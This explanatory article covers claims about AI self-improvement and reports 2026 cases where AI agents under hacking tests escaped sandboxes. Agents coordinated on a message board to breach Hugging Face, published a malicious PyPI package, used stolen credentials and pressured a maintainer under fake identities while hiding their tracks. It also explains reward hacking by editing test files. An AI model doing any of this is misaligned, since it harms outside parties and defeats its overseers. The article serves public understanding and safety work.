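# Reports of self-improving and hacking AI models: what has been demonstrated and what remains speculative

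## What do "recursive self-improvement" and "autonomous hacking" mean?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system builds a better successor, which is then better at building the next one. Autonomous hacking is a looser term for an AI system breaking into computers without a person directing each step. Until 2026 both were mostly predictions. That summer OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its experimental agents had attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face during internal security tests. In September Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. The Associated Press's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), which ABC News carried, linked fears about self-improving AI to a call by several AI executives that month to slow down. The executives asked for what is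 usually called pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up.

News stories often cover the two subjects together, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A model could be very good at breaking into computers but of little use in designing a better model. The two capabilities do, however, rely on much of the same underlying technology.

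### From model to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot do anything to another computer. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools, such as a command line, a browser or a set of files. Software called a harness gives the model instructions and describes the tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. An agent can take hundreds of these steps while working on a single task.

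In Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?*, Dray Agha of the security company Huntress called this shift from conversation to agents "the game-changer" for hacking, because an agent can run a command, see that it failed and try something else. The shift also changed research work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how employees copied snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then worked with agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

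The systems an agent can reach depend on the computer and network it runs on. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep the agent from reaching other systems, typically an isolated machine with little or no internet connection. It can fail because its software has flaws or because people get its settings wrong. Live Science attributes an incident at Meta to a configuration mistake that gave a model internet access, in which case the model did not have to break out of the sandbox.

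Safeguards limit what a deployed model will do with the access it has. They include refusals learned in training, filters on inputs and outputs, standing instructions (the system prompt), and other models that review the model's behaviour.

Developers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability, because a model that refuses to break into a practice network hasn't shown whether it could. These tests measure capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, rather than propensity, which is how often it does it without being asked. Developers want to know the worst case because users find wordings that get around refusals, and a thief who copied the model could train it to stop refusing. The result may also matter for a developer's own policy, which may require stronger protection once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold.

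This kind of test is risky because, with the safeguards off, only the sandbox and any monitoring the testers have set up contain a model working on an attack at full strength. The model may also be internal-only, meaning that the developer uses it but has not released it. A break-in under those conditions is good evidence of capability, but weak evidence of propensity, meaning how often a released model with its safeguards on would do the same.

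### How training can strengthen the wrong behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the variant behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics, in which a program checks the model's answers and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely.

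The weak point is the checking program. Suppose a model has to repair a piece of software, and each attempt scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail. The model makes eight attempts. Seven are ordinary repairs that don't work, and the eighth edits the test file so that every test passes. The average score is 1/8. A common training rule compares each attempt's score with that average, regardless of how the model got the score. It makes the steps in the eighth attempt more probable, because that attempt scored 7/8 above average, and makes the ordinary repairs less probable, because they scored 1/8 below.

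Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Training on many thousands of tasks could strengthen a more general tendency than editing test files, such as finding whatever determines the score and acting on it directly. If the score is determined on someone else's server, the same tendency could lead a model to try to get out of its sandbox and reach that server. This is a plausible mechanism for a break-in, but the records of a particular break-in are needed to tell whether it explains that one.

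### Where the idea of self-improvement comes from

The classic argument about recursive self-improvement comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 essay by Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

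The argument leaves two things out. It starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so it doesn't apply to systems that are excellent at some parts of research and poor at others. It also doesn't establish how much better the next machine would be, or how long it would take to design. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", the thesis that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Someone who doubts the explosion can accept every step Good makes and reject that premise.

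The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which collects definitions from 28 publications, quotes his 2007 account of a "seed AI", a system built to understand and modify itself. In that account, the system can start improving itself before it surpasses people, though Yudkowsky expected "true" recursive self-improvement only after it had gained considerable general intelligence. According to a summary that circulates on the forum LessWrong, his 2008 blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* argued that a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway, when applied to itself. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

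Today's systems do not look much like a seed AI. LessWrong's own reference entry, *Recursive self-improvement*, lists neural networks among the designs that would have a *harder* time improving themselves, and every current language model is a neural network. Such a model does not open up its own workings and rewrite them. It contributes by writing training code, generating data and running experiments, and out of that work comes a different model. (Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase is supposed to be.)

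The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has drifted and is still not settled. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. The Associated Press found that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is years old, computer scientist John Thickstun told the AP, since people have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, criticizes the technical literature's vocabulary for conflating bounded refinement, which is already routine in industry,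 with open-ended self-improvement.

### Five levels

A claim that "AI is building itself" can mean any of five things.

| Level | What the models do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Produce much of the code that goes into new models | Decide what to build, direct the work, review it |
| Speeding up researchers | Shorten the time people need to reach a given result | Choose the questions and judge the answers |
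| Leading projects under supervision | Complete most of a project from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course, approve the output |
| Building a successor without people | Carry out every step from research idea to finished model | Nothing the work depends on |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Improve the builder enough in each round that progress keeps speeding up | Add no growing supply of labour or computing power |

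The top three rows are accurately called AI-assisted research, because people set the direction and models do part of the work. Demonstrating what one row describes does not establish the next.

Making coding faster speeds up research by a smaller factor, because coding is only part of the work. If a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on code, and a model makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days, a speedup of about 1.6 times. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has run into it, with human review becoming a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. Progress can also speed up without researchers working faster. The acceleration factor, which is the present rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period, can rise because models help, but also because a company has hired more people or bought more chips.

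The term "leads" comes from a scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (autonomous, with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Anthropic applied the scale to its work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that in August 2026, 26% of that work was at the "leads" level and none was at the autonomous level. Claude can meet the definition of "leads" without setting any of Anthropic's research agenda.

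Even a score of 5 on many separate tasks would not amount to building a successor without people, because someone must still choose among the tasks and combine the results. The first successor built without people might also be a poor one. The analyst Ajeya Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a sector going without humans, "painstakingly limping along". A laboratory run this way would be improving its AI without people, but more slowly than before.

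Whether a closed loop accelerates depends on how much each round adds. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100, in arbitrary units. If every round adds 10, the system improves steadily and reaches 200 after ten rounds. If every round adds 10% of current ability, it reaches about 259 after ten rounds, and the gains keep growing. If the first round adds 10 and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total never passes 120. The system improves itself in all three cases, but only the second fits the idea of an explosion, and even then the speed depends on how long each round takes. The evidence so far is thin. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, reports that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating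 self-improvement.

The stages in the table could occur out of order. In Clark's prosaic version, a fixed number of researchers using ever better models might in principle accelerate progress before any model could work alone.

### Four questions about an "autonomous" attack

"Autonomous" hides as much variety as "self-improving" does. It helps to ask who chose the task, who chose the target, who chose the means, and who had permitted the action. ("Chose" carries no theory of machine minds here. It means that the decision first appears in the model's output and not in a person's instructions.)

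In a hypothetical case, a bakery chain's online orders stop reaching its kitchens. The manager asks an agent to fix the problem and gives it access to the bakery's servers. The agent traces the fault to a server that belongs to the delivery company. It finds a password in an old email from one of the delivery company's technicians, uses it to log in, and changes a setting, which gets the orders through again.

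The manager chose the task, but the agent chose the means. It also chose the target, since the manager had mentioned only the bakery's machines. The manager had allowed work on the bakery's servers, but the delivery company had not given any permission. The login was therefore an unauthorised action, meaning an action outside what the agent's operator, or the owner of the affected system, had permitted. This is true even though the task was innocent and the manager is happy with the outcome.

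Small changes to the story would change the answers. If the manager had told the agent to get into the delivery company's server, a person would have chosen the target, and the case would be an ordinary break-in with a new tool. If the delivery company had hired the bakery's agent to test its defences, the same login would be legitimate. The commands could be identical in every version, so no one can tell from a technical log alone whether an attack was "autonomous" in the sense that worries people.

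The agent's choice of means is the least remarkable of the four answers, because people use agents to make that choice. Anthropic used an automated classifier to sort the decisions in sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. The answers about target and permission matter most.

Antonino Vaccaro, who teaches business ethics at IESE Business School, told Live Science that people need to be wary of what "autonomous" means when it describes AI, since the models form no intentions and follow the objectives people set. Agha compared them to a "literal-minded intern who breaks the law to finish a spreadsheet faster". This is a fair correction to talk of malicious machines, but an agent carrying out a task someone set can still break the law by entering a server without the owner's permission.

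### Grades of evidence

Claims about hacking and self-improvement vary widely in how well they are supported, and can be sorted into four grades. A claim is *observed and independently checked* if someone outside the developer has examined the records or reproduced the result. It is *reported by the developer alone* if the developer measured something and nobody else has seen the data. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 was in this grade when it was published. A claim is *inferred from observations* if it goes beyond what anyone recorded, as all statements about why an agent did something do. It is a *forecast* if it is about something that has not happened yet, such as Anthropic's suggestion that AI systems could handle tasks of several weeks in 2027.

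One document can contain several grades. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders saw the benchmark scores, so those belong in the top grade. The doubling is an inference from the scores. METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the speed-up requires further inference, and Salvaggio notes that METR attached "substantial uncertainty" to it. Anthropic also redacted much of the supporting evidence, so readers can't check most of METR's reasoning.

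Break-ins are easier to check than research claims because an intrusion leaves traces on someone else's computer, and the owner can publish them, while a laboratory holds its own research records. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes public information on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

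## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had not asked them to, and did not realise what they had done until 20 July. The break-in is the best-documented case of its kind. Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI published a technical report on it in August, and three outside investigators wrote a separate report on how the agents behaved.

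### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each task specifies a flaw in a program on a separate machine, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

OpenAI ran the test on two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size that it had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and let some agents work for far longer than its products allow.

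The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents often need to install software. OpenAI therefore used JFrog's Artifactory software to run an internal package server, which held copies of public software libraries. Many of the agents shared one login to this server, and it became their main way out of the sandboxes.

### Two months of warning signs

The first signs came during training, before the ExploitGym runs. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get them through the package server, failed, and left a stray file behind. Four days later another agent, which was missing a protein database, left a note on the server for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across notes like this and began to leave their own, which the shared login let them do without hacking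 anything.

By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet, with some help from messages other agents had posted. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time. On the same day, agents in an unrelated research run found six Hugging Face users' access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository and a relay for web traffic on the platform. This was more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face itself in July, and OpenAI has found no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

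On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network and raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

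The agents carried on for another week. They installed their own scripts on the server and exchanged commands and credentials, until they generated so much activity that the server went offline late on 4 July. Investigators then found the unauthorised administrator account and the scripts. OpenAI took the server down, brought a rebuilt one online early on 6 July, and reported the flaw to JFrog the same day.

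The repair closed the route the agents had used but did not address the larger problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why the communication between agents mattered. Yet by OpenAI's account, the staff who responded on 27 June had already traced the activity to a run that was using a message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, an agent reached the public internet again.

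### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The agents soon found a new way to leave messages, in the names of folders on the rebuilt server. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced the main message board to one agent that had concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages.

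The board made each agent's discoveries available to all the others, which changed what they could achieve. An agent nearing the end of its computing budget could hand its notes to another with plenty left. One agent took over its predecessor's work this way and later assigned jobs to hundreds of others. The agents developed rules for claiming shared infrastructure and for vetoing risky actions, but did not always follow them. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a proposal and then went ahead.

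On 9 July the agents took over a test environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. They did not breach Modal's own platform. The same morning, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might be relevant to its task, and asked whether anyone had credentials. On 10 July another agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them.

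The break-in began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. An agent had uploaded a dataset built so that processing it made a Hugging Face server return confidential information about itself, including credentials for internal systems. Other agents copied the method. That afternoon, an agent exploited a different flaw to run its own commands on one of the workers, the programs that process datasets for the platform. According to OpenAI, the agents went from controlling a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

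On 12 July the agents copied private data. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to change the code. This set off an automated process, but the draft closed without becoming part of Hugging Face's software. Hugging Face locked the agents out that day.

Much of the attack had already stopped by then, for reasons nobody has explained publicly. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them. The intrusion therefore doesn't show how far the agents would have got if they had all kept running.

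### How the companies discovered they had the same incident

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. By then, the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run.

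OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure as a worried customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026) noted this with evident amusement in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. Agents, some running on a different internal model, had been gaining control of OpenAI's own machines. The alert gave no sign that Hugging Face was involved, but the next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its part in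 the incident on 21 July, ten weeks after the first note on the package server.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has published a test of that claim. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the run continue.

### The scale of the intrusion

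According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained full control of at least one underlying machine and collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The security training organisation SANS says Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

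SANS also reports that Hugging Face said the agents took no user data. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's later account, which says agents copied rows from private datasets and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to the user, but it may not have been personal, since it came from CyberGym, another hacking benchmark.

The most widely quoted measure of the attack is about 17,600 actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's explanation of the figure. The company's analysts recovered the actions from logs on a sandbox the agents had launched the attack from, and matched them with the platform's own logs. The actions run from 9 to 13 July. The true total could be higher, because the analysts may not have recovered every action.

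The agents carried out 28% of these actions on 9 and 10 July, when they were doing preparation and reconnaissance before the break-in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The two days of preparation explain why some accounts say the attack lasted more than four days, while Hugging Face says the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems, as quoted in the link post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

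Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the main board, more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

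Accounts differ over which dates these numbers cover. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, gives 7–13 July. The count runs from the first message on the main board, on the evening of 8 July, to 13 July. It excludes the messages from May and June, which OpenAI says it erased when it replaced the package server on 6 July, and a smaller board that agents started about five hours before the main one.

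### What each model did

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal-only model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be about 35 of the 700 attackers. Sol's share was higher, about 10%, in the transcripts that OpenAI selected by searching for agents that had used the message board (122 of 1,196).

According to OpenAI, the internal-only model was the one that carried out the main chain of the attack. Its agents found the exposed credentials, took the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server, built a channel for controlling compromised workers and reached the clusters behind them.

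Sol agents mostly repeated or extended what others had done. One used the same method to run commands on a different worker, but Hugging Face's access controls blocked its attempts to go further. Two others read small amounts of protected data using credentials from production systems, in one case a credential taken from the board.

A publicly available model, with its safeguards reduced, could therefore break into part of a real company's production system once other agents had worked out how. OpenAI's account doesn't show whether Sol agents would have found the way in alone, because there were few of them and they had the board to help them.

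### Who established what

| Finding | Where it comes from | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers were OpenAI's agents | Records of both companies | The credentials, server address and storage account matched |
| Messages, server compromise and alerts, May to 6 July | OpenAI's records | Wijk and colleagues read one transcript from the period |
| About 17,600 actions, 9–13 July | Hugging Face's logs and logs from the agents' launchpad | OpenAI's timeline covers the same days |
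| Code run on 41 workers, four repositories downloaded | OpenAI's report | The extent of the breach was outside the investigators' remit |
| About 1,200 agents, 70,000 messages and files, 700 attackers | Wijk and colleagues' count | They tested whether OpenAI's data were complete |

The attacker's identity is the best-supported finding, because companies on both sides of the attack reported it and neither had a reason to invent it. The events of May and June are the least well supported, because almost all the reporting on them comes from OpenAI, though they are embarrassing enough that it had little reason to exaggerate them. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes list eight security flaws credited to OpenAI, which partly supports OpenAI's account. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings in its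 report.

Much of what people know about the agents' behaviour depends on an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. OpenAI provided more data when the investigators asked, but they could not search its systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal-only model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators did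 not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not set out to verify it.

Because they depended on OpenAI's selection of transcripts, they tested whether it was complete. They picked 100 board messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The test could not detect anything missing from the copy of the board, but it makes it unlikely that OpenAI held back the transcripts of many important participants.

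Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol made mistakes, some of which they took a while to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Because Sol was one of the models under investigation, they also could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked, although every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The number of attackers and the descriptions of how the agents behaved therefore depend more on a model's judgement than the number of messages does, which is fairly reliable.

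Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for them and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for its openness, but disclosed that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected judgement calls during drafting. METR has described a much fuller inquiry that would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

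### How autonomous was it?

OpenAI's researchers assigned the ExploitGym problems, and every agent the investigators could trace to the attack seems to have started with one. Later, agents also gave each other jobs that no person had written. In a sample of 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined, Sol's analysis found 25 that cited a direct assignment or a division of labour with other agents.

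The agents chose Hugging Face as a target. Their instructions concerned a particular program on a particular test machine, and the idea of going to Hugging Face came up first in the agents' own reasoning, as they looked for ways to get a passing score.

The agents also chose their methods, which included exploiting several flaws that the software's makers did not know about. But people had created some of the openings. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login and reduced their safeguards, and other people had left credentials exposed online. Staff had also let an earlier run continue when they had a chance to stop it. The agents' conduct of the attack can accurately be called autonomous, but human decisions made the attack possible.

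OpenAI had authorised attacks only on the test programs, and neither Hugging Face nor the Modal customer had given permission. Some agents stated this distinction explicitly in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found an agent that identified the activity as malicious and did not take part, but such refusals were very rare. None of the agents whose transcripts they examined tried to alert a human.

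## Which other systems have AI models entered without being asked?

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own test records. It found break-ins at three organisations, and a fourth case in August. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught models targeting real people during one of its tests. In September the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, traced two earlier episodes to OpenAI's agents, one on a German-language wiki and the other on RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language.

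| When (2026) | Model | Task | What it reached | Known harm | Found by | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking exercise built by Irregular | A third party's machine, as administrator | Read one person's personal information, changed settings | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| April to July | Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking exercise built by Irregular | A company's web application and database | Took user data, deleted an account | Anthropic | Irregular |
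| April to July | Claude Mythos 5 | Hacking exercise built by Irregular | A public software registry and a security company's database | Ran malicious code on 15 systems, used stolen credentials | Anthropic | Anthropic, which published the transcript |
| April to July | Anthropic internal-only model | Hacking exercise built by Irregular | A company's application and cloud accounts | Downloaded files, installed a remote-control script | Anthropic | Anthropic |
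| May | OpenAI agents | Fill in spreadsheets, write reports | RubyGems and its documentation service | RubyGems closed registration for four days | Nightingale Collective | OpenAI, in part |
| May to June | OpenAI agents | Timed web research | The German wiki | More than 15,000 edits | Nightingale Collective | OpenAI |
| 25–28 July | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking exercise at AISI | GitHub accounts, a software maintainer and others | None that AISI could find | AISI | OpenAI and GitHub |
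| Reported 29 July | OpenAI model | Hacking exercise built by Irregular | A real website | Used credentials to operate the site | Irregular | OpenAI |

Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to test models before release, built the tests in five of these cases. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* lists Meta among the companies whose agents got out through a misconfiguration in Irregular's tests. In September, Google confirmed a case from Irregular's tests that involved three companies. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites.

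### The tests that Irregular built

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and had identified three cases of intrusion by the end of the second. Each happened during a capture-the-flag exercise on a practice machine, where the model had to retrieve a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they had no internet access. When it published its findings, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

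The largest loss of data was at a company that happened to share its name with Irregular's fictional target. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with the practice machine, searched beyond it and found the real company online. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the most aggressive run, the model took about 1,800 actions on the practice machine before it found the company. It then downloaded every user's email address and deleted an account.

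According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its staff had checked the fictional name but missed the real domain. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company, and the instructions gave the addresses of the practice machines. Models from several developers still targeted the real domain, though rarely. Irregular estimates that such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

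OpenAI (2026) reported a nearly identical case on 4 August. Its model attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site. This was probably the same website as in Anthropic's case. Irregular wrote in August that the disclosures after Anthropic's all concerned one underlying issue, and Opus 4.7 had found accounts on the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI models left there. Adding up the developers' disclosures would therefore count some victims twice.

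Irregular's explanation accounts for only some of the cases, because Irregular attributes the issue to a single exercise. Anthropic's three July cases each came from a different exercise, and the January case came from a fourth.

Claude Mythos 5 made the most elaborate effort. In its exercise, it found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and email providers required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, but it eventually found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. The model took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to publish the package and making the first upload.

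PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

The internal-only model lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours, as configured. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 other targets, assumed neighbouring machines belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's application and cloud accounts. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real. In July, Anthropic saw this as grounds for cautious optimism, because this model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop when it recognised a real target. Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, and the model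 backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays.

In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, and could no longer reach the target. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also found a route to the internet, entered a third party's machine, and used a password from a file there to gain administrator access. Anthropic missed this case in July because its search, which relied on an AI agent, overlooked a set of transcripts. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

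Accounts differ on why the models had internet access. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular, while OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said that the access was meant to make the tests realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular says the access was unintentional, but argues that some tests need the internet because real attackers use it.

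### The UK government's test

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two practice networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

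The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3%). The other five models took none of the actions in their 44 combined runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages on GitHub, where many programmers store and discuss code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left there. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

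That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

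The maintainer rejected the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people's vigilance.

Sol's actions were less dramatic. According to OpenAI, Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside services. Sol also exposed a server carrying attack code to the internet, though the setup didn't work.

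AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. By then the activity had gone on for three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

This case is better supported than Anthropic's four cases. AISI did not build the models and had no product to defend, although it had to explain its own mistakes. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and it helped remove what they had left behind.

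### OpenAI's agents on public websites

The agents that used the German wiki and RubyGems were not doing hacking exercises. OpenAI had given them office and research work.

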